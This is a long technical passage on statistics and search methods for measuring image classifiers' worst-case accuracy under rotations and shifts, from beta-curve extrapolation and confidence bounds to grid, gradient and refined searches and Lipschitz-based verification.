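With n = 100, m = 3 and k = 10, the estimate is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 0.727. For k = 50 it is 0.121, and for k above 97 it is 0, because any 98 of the draws must include a failure. Averaging the estimates over all test pictures gives the attacked accuracy for every k from 1 to 100.

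The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many runs. Each set of k draws is free of failures with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average over all such sets has the same expected value. The average is also less noisy than a single worst-of-10 run because it uses all 100 transformations.

Estimating p as m/n and inserting it in the formula overestimates survival on average, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. In the example, this shortcut gives 0.97^10 = 0.737. They work on language models, where a common measure, Pass^k, is the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at a task. Attacked accuracy has the same formula, with a correct classification in place of a successful attempt.

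The unbiased estimate needs at least k draws. *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016) states this limit for binomial counts in general, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves it for language-model tests. The expected value of any estimate based on n draws is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while (1 − p)^k has degree k, so the two can't be equal for all p if k is larger than n. Any figure for k larger than n therefore depends on an assumption about how p varies between pictures.

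### Extrapolating beyond the last draw

A common assumption is that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1−p)^(β−1). Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives

$$A(k)=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Two measurements are enough to determine α and β. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, A(1) = 0.6093 and A(10) = 0.2013 give α = 0.616 and β = 0.960. The fitted density is highest near p = 0 and almost flat for p above 0.5. Under this fit, p is below 1% for about 6% of the pictures and below 0.1% for 1.4%.

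At k = 775, the fitted curve gives an accuracy of 1.4%, half the 2.80% measured under the grid search. Random variation in the ten draws can't explain the gap, because raising the worst-of-10 accuracy by half a percentage point would increase the prediction only to 1.6%. The same calculation gives mixed results for the other networks.

| Network | Beta prediction at k = 775 | 775-point grid |
|---|---|---|
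| MNIST, standard | 30.0% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 7.3% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.4% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, no crops | 0.7% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 1.5% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, standard | 29.2% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, no crops | 13.7% | 16.52% |

All the predictions are within about six percentage points of the measured accuracy, which is fair for a fit to two numbers. But some are poor in relative terms. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network had four times its predicted accuracy, and the noise-trained MNIST network had a sixth of its predicted accuracy.

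Part of the mismatch may come from comparing random draws with a grid. On the grid, 16% of points have both shifts at their limits of ±3 pixels, while only 2.8% of random draws have both shifts beyond 2.5 pixels in either direction. If a network fails mainly under the largest shifts, as seems plausible for centred digits, the grid is a harder test than 775 random draws. But the grid includes only five values of each shift, 1.5 pixels apart, so it can also miss failures that random draws would find. A run of 775 random draws would show how much of the error comes from the beta curve itself.

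Fitting the curve also assumes that no picture is robust, because A(k) tends to zero for every beta distribution. This assumption would make the predictions too low for any network that has some robust pictures, as they were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A tester could add a separate group of pictures with p = 0 to the model, but its size is hard to estimate from a few draws per picture. A picture with p = 0.001 survives ten draws 99% of the time, almost as often as one with p = 0.

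Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the rarely failing items matter so much. They studied repeated attempts to get language models to solve mathematics problems or produce harmful answers. For each problem or prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail fell exponentially with k, but the average over all of them usually fell much more slowly, as a power of k. They proved that the average follows k^(−α) for large k if the density of p, here the chance that a single attempt succeeds, behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, and that, under mild conditions, only such a density produces this curve. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law, because every harmful prompt worked on it within the budget, which left no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

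In the fitted model, with α = 0.616, doubling the number of draws removes about 35% of the surviving pictures, and a tenfold increase removes about 76%. The fitted accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 5.1% at k = 100 to 1.2% at k = 1,000.

Tironi and colleagues tested how well such a fit extrapolates, using mixtures of up to four beta distributions on 104 combinations of a language model and a set of tasks. From ten attempts per task, they predicted the chance of 60 successes in a row and compared this with an estimate from 80 attempts. The average error was 4.89 percentage points, against 11.95 points when they inserted each task's observed success rate in the formula. The direct unbiased estimate was more accurate whenever the number of attempts was at least k. They extrapolated by a factor of six, while going from 10 draws to 775 means extrapolating by a factor of 78. With five attempts at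 each of 30 tasks, their 95% confidence intervals were already 25 to 30 points wide.

### Estimating the worst draw from the others

A count of failures doesn't show how close the correct draws came to failing. A tester could use this information by applying extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each picture, the tester would record the margin defined in the previous section, which is positive when the network is wrong, and fit a curve to the highest values. If the highest of 100 margins is −0.05 but the fitted curve extends to +0.02, the picture is probably not robust, even though every draw was correct.

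Random sampling works best when the margin has one broad, smooth peak inside the range. Near such a peak, the margin falls in proportion to the square of the distance from it, so the part of the three-dimensional range where the margin is within ε of the peak has a volume proportional to ε^(3/2). The gap between the highest draw and the peak then shrinks as k^(−2/3), so 1,000 times as many draws make it about 100 times smaller. If the highest margin is in a corner of the range and the margin falls off linearly from there, the volume is proportional to ε³, and the same increase in draws makes the gap only about ten times smaller.

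The method fails when there is a narrow second peak that none of the draws landed on, because the draws then carry no information about it. If a peak covers 0.1% of the range, 100 random draws will all miss it about nine times out of ten. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) makes the general point that a useful estimate beyond the highest observed value requires assumptions about the tail of the distribution. Those assumptions are doubtful for rotations and shifts, because Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual pictures and found many separate local peaks.

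Recent applications in other fields have had reasonable success. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) predicted the largest difference in resource use between program inputs. Its predictions were never too low for the larger Java libraries in the study, and they were close to the true maximum in four of nine cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each query in a set was to produce a harmful answer, then fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger sets. When it used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar forecasts to unseen queries.

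These language-model forecasts concern the items most likely to fail, while attacked accuracy at a large k depends on the pictures least likely to fail, so the method doesn't apply directly. A tenfold error would also be large here, since it could mean needing 3,000 draws instead of 300. Extreme-value estimates are better for choosing which surviving pictures to test with more draws than for replacing the attacked accuracy.

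### Separating the sources of noise

The measured accuracy depends on which transformations are drawn and on which test images are chosen, because some images are harder than others. Wang (2025) separates the corresponding effects for language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using the law of total variance to split the total variance into the average variance within each question and the variance between questions.

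For a worst-of-k attack, s = (1 − p)^k, so the variance s(1 − s) from the previous section equals (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k). Its average over pictures is A(k) − A(2k). The total variance per picture is A(k) − A(k)², so the choice of test pictures contributes the remaining A(2k) − A(k)².

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the fitted beta curve gives A(20) = 13.4%, and the measured A(10) is 20.13%. These values give the following standard deviations.

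| Source of noise | Variance per picture | 10,000 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.067 | 0.26 points | 0.82 points |
| Choice of test pictures | 0.094 | 0.31 points | 0.97 points |
| Both | 0.161 | 0.40 points | 1.27 points |

Repeating the attack and averaging the results reduces only the noise from the random draws of transformations. Using more test pictures reduces both this noise and the noise from the choice of pictures. The latter matters only if the tester wants to generalise to photographs beyond these 10,000.

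Testing two networks on the same pictures can remove much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose b pictures survive only with network A and c only with network B. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n when the difference is small. Pictures that give the same result for both networks add nothing to this error. In Wang's example of 164 programming questions and models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers can reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

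### A ranking that reverses

Drawing more random transformations per picture can change which of two networks looks more robust. Suppose network A has a probability p = 0.05 of failing on each draw for every picture, while network B always fails on 20% of the pictures and never on the rest. With one draw, A has an expected accuracy of 95% and B has 80%. With ten independent draws, A falls to about 60% and B stays at 80%. A first falls below B at the fifth draw.

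The standard and noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Engstrom and colleagues also change places.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unmodified | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | 775-point grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| Noise-trained | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 6.02% |

The standard network leads by 0.75 points under worst-of-10 and trails by 3.22 points on the grid. With 10,000 test pictures, the lead under worst-of-10 could easily be chance. It is about two standard deviations even if we count only the noise from the draws. The standard network's lead on one random draw is 2.60 points, or nearly four standard deviations, and the grid difference is about eleven standard deviations. The reversal between one draw and the grid is therefore real for these two networks, and worst-of-10 falls near the point where their curves cross.

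The noise-trained network misclassifies more than twice as many unmodified pictures, and such pictures probably also fail under many transformations. This lowers its accuracy at small budgets. At large budgets these pictures no longer matter to the comparison, because the standard network has failed on nearly all of their counterparts as well. The comparison then depends on how many pictures fail rarely or never, and the noise-trained network has more of them. The fitted beta curves cross, but at k = 775 they put the noise-trained network ahead by only 0.1 points, so extrapolating from one and ten draws would have missed most of the difference.

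A difference between two networks may not hold for their training methods in general. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 9.52% over five training runs of a standard CIFAR-10 network, on a grid of the same size. The standard error was 0.66 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, so retraining both networks could shrink the 3.22-point gap considerably or reverse it. Rowe and colleagues' networks, mentioned in the opening section, did rank the other way on a grid of 300 transformations. The 2019 paper also reports that the accuracy of one network trained on transformed pictures fell from 68.14% on the 775-point grid to 65.69% on a finer grid of 7,500 points, so the 775-point grid had not found the worst case either.

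Two attacked accuracies are comparable only at the same k, and their order may still change at a larger k. Publishing the accuracy at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 draws would reveal such a change within that range. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) similarly reports survival rates for time limits between 0.1 and 5 seconds, for a system that estimates an object's position and orientation.

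### What 100 draws without a failure support

Suppose a picture survives 100 random transformations. If p were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so a value that high is hard to believe. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 100 correct draws have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/100} = 0.0295.$$

For n draws without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with formalizing the rule for medical data. The bound requires independent draws from the full range and applies only to the distribution the tester used. If a real camera tilts mostly in one direction, the model's failure rate on its images can exceed 3% even when p is below 3%.

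The 95% means that for any picture with p above 2.95%, fewer than 5% of runs would give 100 correct draws and so a wrong bound. It doesn't mean that 95% of the surviving pictures have p below 2.95%. In a test set of 10,000 pictures that all have p = 3%, about 475 would survive 100 draws, and the bound would be slightly wrong for all of them.

A tester who wants a bound that holds for all 10,000 pictures at once can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them. Each picture then gets an error probability of 0.0005%, and 100 draws without a failure support only p < 11.5%. Lowering the joint bound to 3% takes 401 draws per picture, only about four times as many, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of pictures.

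A hundred correct draws do little to distinguish between smaller values of p. Kaur asks how strongly a run without failures favours one failure rate over another in tests that try to make language models produce harmful answers. Halving the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate takes 138 trials without a failure, and reducing them tenfold takes 458. The same arithmetic applies to transformations, so 100 correct draws reduce those odds by only 40%.

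No number of random draws can show that p = 0. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) repeats Hanley and Lippman-Hand's warning that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. After a million correct draws, the upper bound on p is still 0.0003%, and a part of the range that small contains infinitely many transformations.

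## What random sampling misses and which searches find more

A classifier that labels an image correctly under 100 random transformations may still misclassify it in a small region of the allowed range. The size, shape and position of that region affect how hard it is to find, and some searches are much better than others at finding regions of certain shapes.

### Failures that random draws rarely hit

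Suppose a network misclassifies a picture only at angles between 17.0° and 17.1°, whatever the shift. This band takes up 0.1° of a 60° range, so a random draw lands in it with probability p = 1/600, and 100 random draws all miss it 85% of the time.

A failure may also need a particular combination of parameters. If the angle and both shifts must each fall within a certain 5% of their ranges, the failing region measures 3° by 0.3 pixels by 0.3 pixels. With 100 random draws, there is a 99.4% chance of meeting any given one of these conditions at least once. But a single draw meets all three with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, so 100 draws find the failure only 1.2% of the time.

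The grid results of Engstrom and colleagues put bounds on how many pictures fail only when they are both rotated and shifted. On MNIST, the standard network failed on 29.0% of the pictures under rotations alone, 10.2% under shifts alone, and 74.0% under both together, so at least 34.8% of the pictures failed only under the combination. On CIFAR-10, it failed on 75.3% under rotations alone and 97.2% under both together, so at most 21.9% needed the combination.

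Uniform random draws seldom land near the largest rotations and shifts, which are plausible causes of failure because they distort a picture most. Only one draw in 1,000 lands near one of the range's eight corners, with all three parameters in the top or bottom 5% of their ranges, so 100 draws miss every corner 90% of the time. Testing the corners directly takes only eight runs of the network.

### Scattered angles and a loss with many peaks

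Engstrom and colleagues plotted the failing angles for 50 random pictures per network and found that they often formed separate groups, with correctly classified angles between them. A tester who checks only the two ends of the range can therefore miss failures in the middle, and correct answers at 10° and 20° don't rule out a failure at 15°.

Many of the local peaks in the loss plots mentioned in the previous section were low. The plots for MNIST pictures had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where a small change in angle or shift barely affects the loss and so doesn't show where to search next.

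### Why 200 gradient steps did worse than ten random draws

A gradient search starts at a random transformation and computes how the loss changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range, which is enough to cross the whole range. The table gives the accuracy after this search.

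| Network | One random draw | 200 gradient steps | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% |

For the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the gradient search found about as many failures as a single random draw. The search usually ends at a local maximum of the loss near its starting point, and further steps don't help if the network classifies the picture correctly there. Ten random draws test ten independent transformations. For a picture with p = 0.1, where each draw has a 10% chance of causing a failure, they find at least one failure 65% of the time. One gradient search takes far more computation and does better only if more than 65% of the possible starting points lead to a failure.

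Gradient steps helped much more on the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, perhaps because noise training had made its loss smoother. Ten random draws still found more failures on that network than the gradient steps did.

The same gradient method works very well for attacks with pixel noise. Engstrom and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the local peaks in the loss had similar heights, so it hardly mattered which one a search reached. The number of parameters also matters, because random guessing works fairly well with only three parameters but is a very weak attack in pixel space. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each one changes slightly in the direction that raises the loss, the effects add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel. For a network that responds linearly, with gradient values that follow a bell curve, the coordinated change has about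 0.8 × √3072, or 44, times the effect of typical random noise of the same size.

### What a grid leaves out

The 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues has angles 2° apart and, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, shifts 1.5 pixels apart. On ImageNet, where shifts of up to 24 pixels are allowed, they are 12 pixels apart. Failures can easily lie between these points. The next table compares the grid with 775 uniform random draws on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, for failures of the sizes discussed above.

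| Failing part of the range | Found by the grid | Found by 775 random draws |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.1° band of angles, any shift | 5% | 73% |
| 5% of each parameter, away from the edges | 4% | 9% |
| 5% of each parameter, in a corner | 100% | 9% |

The grid does badly on the narrow band because it tests only 31 angles, each with 25 shifts, while the random draws test 775 different angles. The grid always succeeds in the corner because it includes the limits of every parameter. A tester with 775 runs per picture could therefore test the eight corners first and use the other 767 runs for random draws.

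Extra parameters, such as scaling or shearing, make the grid coarser if the cost stays the same.

| Number of parameters | Grid values per parameter | Total points | Gap between angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 775 | 775 | 0.08° |
| 2 | 27 | 729 | 2.3° |
| 3 | 9 | 729 | 7.5° |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 15° |
| 6 | 3 | 729 | 30° |

Each random draw tests a new angle, so the chance of hitting a narrow band of angles doesn't fall as parameters are added. Random sampling loses this advantage over a grid when a failure occurs only at a particular combination of parameter values. If each of six parameters must fall within a specific 5% of its range, the failure occupies one part in 64 million of the search space, and neither method has a realistic chance of finding it.

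A finer grid still leaves gaps between its points, though smaller ones. Ruling out failures in those gaps requires a proven limit on how fast the network's output can change. The next section explains this limit.

### Draws near the edges and local refinement

A search can make better use of a fixed number of tries by concentrating on likely places or by following up promising draws. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) tested both ideas in *TSS*, a paper mainly about certification. Their Random+ attack draws each parameter from a beta distribution with both shape parameters equal to 0.5, which favours values near the limits. A draw then falls in the top 5% of a parameter's range 14.4% of the time. At least one of 775 such draws would land in the corner block from the grid comparison 90% of the time, compared with 9% for uniform draws. Random+ is less likely to find a block of the same size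 in the middle of the range, where its success rate is 2.5%, compared with 9% for uniform draws.

Their other attack adds local refinement:

1. Draw a starting transformation in the same way as Random+.
2. Move one parameter at a time up or down by a tenth of its range. This gives two candidates per parameter.
3. Move any candidate that lies outside the range back to the limit.
4. Run the network on all candidates and continue from the one that raises the loss most.
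5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds, then check the label of the final transformation.

Li and colleagues call this attack PGD, after projected gradient descent, the standard gradient method, although it compares nearby transformations instead of computing a gradient for the angle. They tested undefended networks on 500 pictures per dataset. Each cell below gives the remaining accuracy for 10 and for 100 starts. In the first two attacks, a start is a single draw.

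| Test | Uniform draws | Random+ | Refined starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 27.2% / 12.2% | 15.4% / 11.0% | 16.4% / 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 31.6% / 21.6% | 32.2% / 21.4% | 25.2% / 23.2% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 47.8% / 40.0% | 45.0% / 38.8% | 39.6% / 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.6% / 13.0% | 18.8% / 9.4% | 12.2% / 9.0% |

With ten starts, refinement lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points more than uniform draws did, but it also required many more runs of the network. Each refined start takes about 20 runs for one parameter and 40 for two, so ten refined starts for rotation take about 200. A hundred uniform draws take half as many runs, and they left lower accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about the same on ImageNet. When brightness could change too, 100 Random+ draws left accuracy at 9.4%, while ten refined starts left it at 12.2%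 with four times as many runs. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance, since the standard deviation from the draws can reach 2.2 points with 500 pictures.

At 100 starts, the refined attack found fewer failures than plain random draws in two of the four tests. Li and colleagues suspect that maximising the loss sometimes leads the search away from a failure. The attack checks only the final transformation of each start, and a correct classification can have a higher loss than a wrong one, as in the earlier cat example. The search may therefore begin at a failure and end at a correct answer. The step size also limits the search. Each step is a tenth of the range, so with a 60° range, each start can reach only angles that are multiples of 6° away, unless it hits a limit of the range.

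A tester can fix both problems. Counting every misclassification along the way ensures that refinement never finds fewer failures than the starting points alone would. Halving the step whenever no candidate raises the loss lets the search examine narrower peaks.

Results from several searches also combine easily, because a picture fails the worst-case test if any search finds a misclassification. But only the independent uniform draws support the upper bound on p from the previous section.

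### Searching for the smallest transformation that changes the label

In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) made gradient search work for a slightly different task. Their algorithm, ManiFool, searches for the smallest transformation that changes the label, as the grid-based Manitest algorithm from the opening section does. It does not limit the search to a fixed range.

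ManiFool starts from the unmodified picture, chooses a rival label, and computes how each pixel would have to change for the rival's score to match the current label's. Most such changes would not look like a rotation or shift, so it keeps only the part that a small geometric transformation can produce. It then chooses the step size that brings the two scores as close as possible, adds some momentum from the previous step to get past small bumps, and transforms the picture. It repeats these steps until the label changes or it reaches its iteration limit. After trying the most probable rival labels, ManiFool returns the smallest successful transformation. It measures size much as Manitest does, but along a direct path from the original picture instead of the shortest one.

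Kanbak and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 1,000 MNIST pictures.

| Allowed transformations | Average size, ManiFool | Average size, Manitest | Time per picture, ManiFool | Time per picture, Manitest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shifts | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

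ManiFool found transformations 1% to 9% larger than Manitest's, so it came close to the best transformation on the grid. With three or four parameters, it was also about six to ten times as fast.

These results are consistent with the poor gradient results above, because a search without a range can continue past a low peak until a large transformation changes the label, whereas a search within ±30° has to stop at the limit. To use ManiFool in a worst-case test, a tester would have to check whether each result lies inside the chosen range. The tester should also apply the combined transformation once to the original picture and check the label again, because the published algorithm transforms an already transformed picture at each step, which can add blur.

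The comparison covers only a small MNIST network. Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool on ImageNet networks, where Manitest was too slow to check the results. Engstrom and colleagues object that, with so many local peaks, nobody knows how close ManiFool's results there come to the true minimum. Its ImageNet scores are therefore upper estimates of robustness, like attacked accuracy.

### When rotation and shift interact

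Some searches save runs by measuring the effect of each parameter separately and adding the effects. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) shows that this can fail even for tiny transformations.

The reason is bilinear interpolation. Suppose a white pixel with brightness 1 sits between two black neighbours. Moving the picture t pixels left or right (with t below 1) lowers the brightness at that position to 1 − t. If a rotation moves this part of the picture 0.3 pixels to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels to the left, the two movements cancel and the brightness stays at 1. Each movement alone would lower the brightness to 0.7, so adding their separate effects would wrongly predict 0.4.

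Bounja and Sakat therefore add up the movements at each pixel before calculating the change in brightness. They use the unmodified picture and the network's gradient to estimate how every combination of rotation and shift would change the margin between the top label and one rival. This estimate is piecewise linear, so a program can find its lowest value exactly by checking a limited number of points. They then need to run the network only once, on the transformation with the lowest estimate, to see whether the label changes.

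The experiment used 512 CIFAR-10 images, with rotations of up to 0.2° and shifts of up to 0.1 pixels. The combined estimate led to 51 label changes, and adding separate effects led to 41. Eleven images changed label only with the combined estimate, and one changed only with the separate effects. The gain is modest, and a search based on small trial transformations in many directions also found 51 label changes.

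Another test used ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and 256 new photographs, half of them chosen because the network's top labels were nearly tied. Shifts of up to 0.4 pixels and rotations of up to about 0.15° changed the top label in 18.7% of 16,384 transformed pictures. The combined estimate was wrong about whether the label would change in 10.23% of cases, compared with 11.97% for the estimate based on separate effects.

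This method is most useful for finding a harmful combination close to the original picture. Its approximation gets worse as the transformation grows, so it can't replace a search over ±30° and ±3 pixels. Simple sampling is also competitive at small scales. On 128 CIFAR-10 pictures near a decision boundary, Bounja and Sakat estimated how often a transformation would reverse the order of two labels. Their formula was off by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points for 64 direct runs of the network.

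### Tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, show similar weaknesses. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of four, wrapping the part that left one side around to the other. It also rotated pictures by 30° in each direction, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on newer models. Both papers measured how often a single change altered the answer and how many pictures had at least one altered answer.

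| Model | Shifts: single changes | Shifts: pictures affected | Rotations: single changes | Rotations: pictures affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 16.6% |

The last row comes from Wani and colleagues, who used a different set of questions. They also found that larger models gave more correct answers but were no less sensitive to the changes. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

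GPT-4o's changed answers were concentrated in some pictures, as with the older classifiers. If each of the eight shifts had independently changed the answer with 8% probability for every picture, about 49% of the pictures would have been affected, but only 19% were. Roughly two fifths of the shifts changed the answer for an affected picture, so a few random draws would find most of these pictures.

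A changed answer isn't always an error. For Qwen3-VL-2B, Wani and colleagues counted 694 shifts that turned a correct answer into a wrong one and 618 that did the reverse. A 30° rotation can also change the correct answer to a question about direction. The shares of pictures with changed answers therefore can't be subtracted from ordinary accuracy to get accuracy under attack.

They also give little information about rare failures, because the tests used few transformations and never combined a rotation with a shift. In one example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly recognised two monarch butterflies in a photograph but answered "no" after a shift of two pixels to the left. A test that moves the image in steps of four pixels would skip that shift.

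## When a finite set of test points can prove robustness

The test used four-pixel steps, so it missed the two-pixel shift that changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about the butterflies. Testing all 33 whole-pixel shifts from −16 to 16 would have caught it. If none of the 33 had changed the answer, the test would have proved the answer robust to whole-pixel shifts in that range, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

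Testing proves robustness in two situations. The first is when the range of transformations produces only finitely many images and the tester checks them all. The second is when a known limit on how fast the network's output can change rules out failures between the tested points.

### Ranges with finitely many pictures

Whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 versions of an image. Running the network on all of them gives the exact worst-case accuracy over these shifts. Random sampling is wasteful here because it would take about 220 draws on average to include all 49. The proof covers only whole-pixel shifts, so the network could still fail on a shift of half a pixel.

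Rotations also produce finitely many pictures if the software uses nearest-pixel interpolation, which copies the closest original pixel instead of averaging four. Consider the pixel ten steps to the right of the centre. As the angle grows from 0° to 30°, the point where this pixel gets its brightness moves along a circle. The original pixel closest to that point changes only at 2.9°, 8.6°, 14.5°, 18.2°, 20.5° and 26.7°. The whole picture therefore changes only at angles where at least one pixel switches.

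*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea in a program called VeriVis. For each pixel, VeriVis finds every angle in the range at which the pixel switches. It merges these critical angles into one sorted list, rotates the picture by each and checks whether the network's label changes. The list depends on the size of the picture but not on the network, so the method also works for a network that the tester can only query.

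For rotations of up to 2° in each direction, Pei and colleagues list the following maximum numbers of critical angles.

| Picture width | Critical angles within ±2° |
|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 8,370 |
| 224 pixels | 95,496 |
| 299 pixels | 225,552 |

These counts grow roughly with the cube of the image width. This agrees with *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, which proves that a full turn has fewer than 8m³ critical angles for pixels within a distance m of the centre. At the same rate, a CIFAR-10 image rotated within ±30° would have roughly 4,200 critical angles.

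Pei and colleagues took about 12 minutes to check VGG-19, an ImageNet network, on one picture for rotations within ±2°, using a laptop with a graphics card. A range of ±30° would take about three hours. They did not try rotations on commercial recognition services, which charged about $0.001 per query. At that price and Google's response time of 0.9 seconds, checking 95,496 angles for one picture would cost about $95 and take 24 hours.

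Across six ImageNet networks, each tested on ten pictures, the average share of critical angles that changed the label ranged from 5% to 27%. Random draws would easily find failures that common. Enumeration is more useful when it finds no failure, because it then proves that the label never changes. That label is correct only if the network classified the unmodified picture correctly. Most pictures can fail even a small complete test. Pei and colleagues checked three reflections of each of 100,000 ImageNet pictures, and the MobileNet network kept its label under all three for only 32.8% of them.

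Combining transformations quickly increases the number of runs needed. VeriVis multiplies the numbers of critical values for each transformation, so 4,200 angles and 49 whole-pixel shifts would require about 200,000 runs per picture. There are far more cases if the software combines a rotation with a fractional shift before it looks up the nearest pixel. *Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images* (Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues, 2013) shows that the number of distinct results can then grow with the ninth power of the picture's width. Doubling the width would multiply that number by up to 512, compared with 8 for rotation alone.

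The method fails with bilinear interpolation because even a narrow range of angles produces infinitely many pictures, and Fischer and colleagues call enumeration infeasible in this case. Rounding the brightness to 8-bit values makes the number finite but still very large. By a rough count, rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph within ±30° produces up to 13 million different pictures, compared with 4,200 under nearest-pixel interpolation.

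### A limit on how far the margin can fall

When there are infinitely many pictures, a tester needs information about the angles between the tested ones. Let m(θ) be the true class's score minus the highest rival score at angle θ. This is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value now means a correct classification.

Suppose the margin can't change by more than L per degree:

$$|m(\theta)-m(\theta')| \le L\,|\theta-\theta'| \quad \text{for all angles in the range.}$$

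Any number L for which this holds is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. If the tested angles are h degrees apart and include both ends of the range, every other angle lies within h/2 of a tested angle θᵢ. Its margin is therefore at least

$$m(\theta_i) - \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

If every tested margin exceeds Lh/2, the margin is positive at every angle in the range, so the network is correct at all of them. For example, with L = 0.3 per degree and tests every 2°, every tested margin must exceed 0.3.

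*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves a rule of this kind for a grid over pixel values. Such a grid is infeasible for a whole CIFAR-10 image, but the same kind of rule works for a grid over an angle and two shifts.

A picture can fail this test and still be provably robust, because a large margin at one angle can make up for a small one at the next. The margin can fall by at most L per degree away from either angle, so its lowest possible value between neighbouring tested angles h degrees apart, with margins m₁ and m₂, is (m₁ + m₂ − Lh)/2. The invented margins below illustrate this for L = 0.3.

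| Tested angles | Margins | Lowest possible margin between them | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° and 12° | 0.60 and 0.45 | 0.225 | yes |
| 12° and 14° | 0.45 and 0.20 | 0.025 | yes |
| 14° and 16° | 0.20 and 0.30 | −0.050 | no |
| 14° and 15° | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.075 | yes |
| 15° and 16° | 0.25 and 0.30 | 0.125 | yes |

The tests at 14° and 16° do not rule out a failure between them, but one more test at 15° does. If the margin at 15° had been negative, the extra test would have found a failure instead. Repeated halving therefore eventually either proves a picture robust or finds a failure, unless the picture's lowest margin is exactly zero.

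With several parameters, each one contributes to the possible fall. For a regular grid of angles and shifts, every tested margin must exceed

$$\tfrac12\,(L_\theta h_\theta + L_u h_u + L_v h_v).$$

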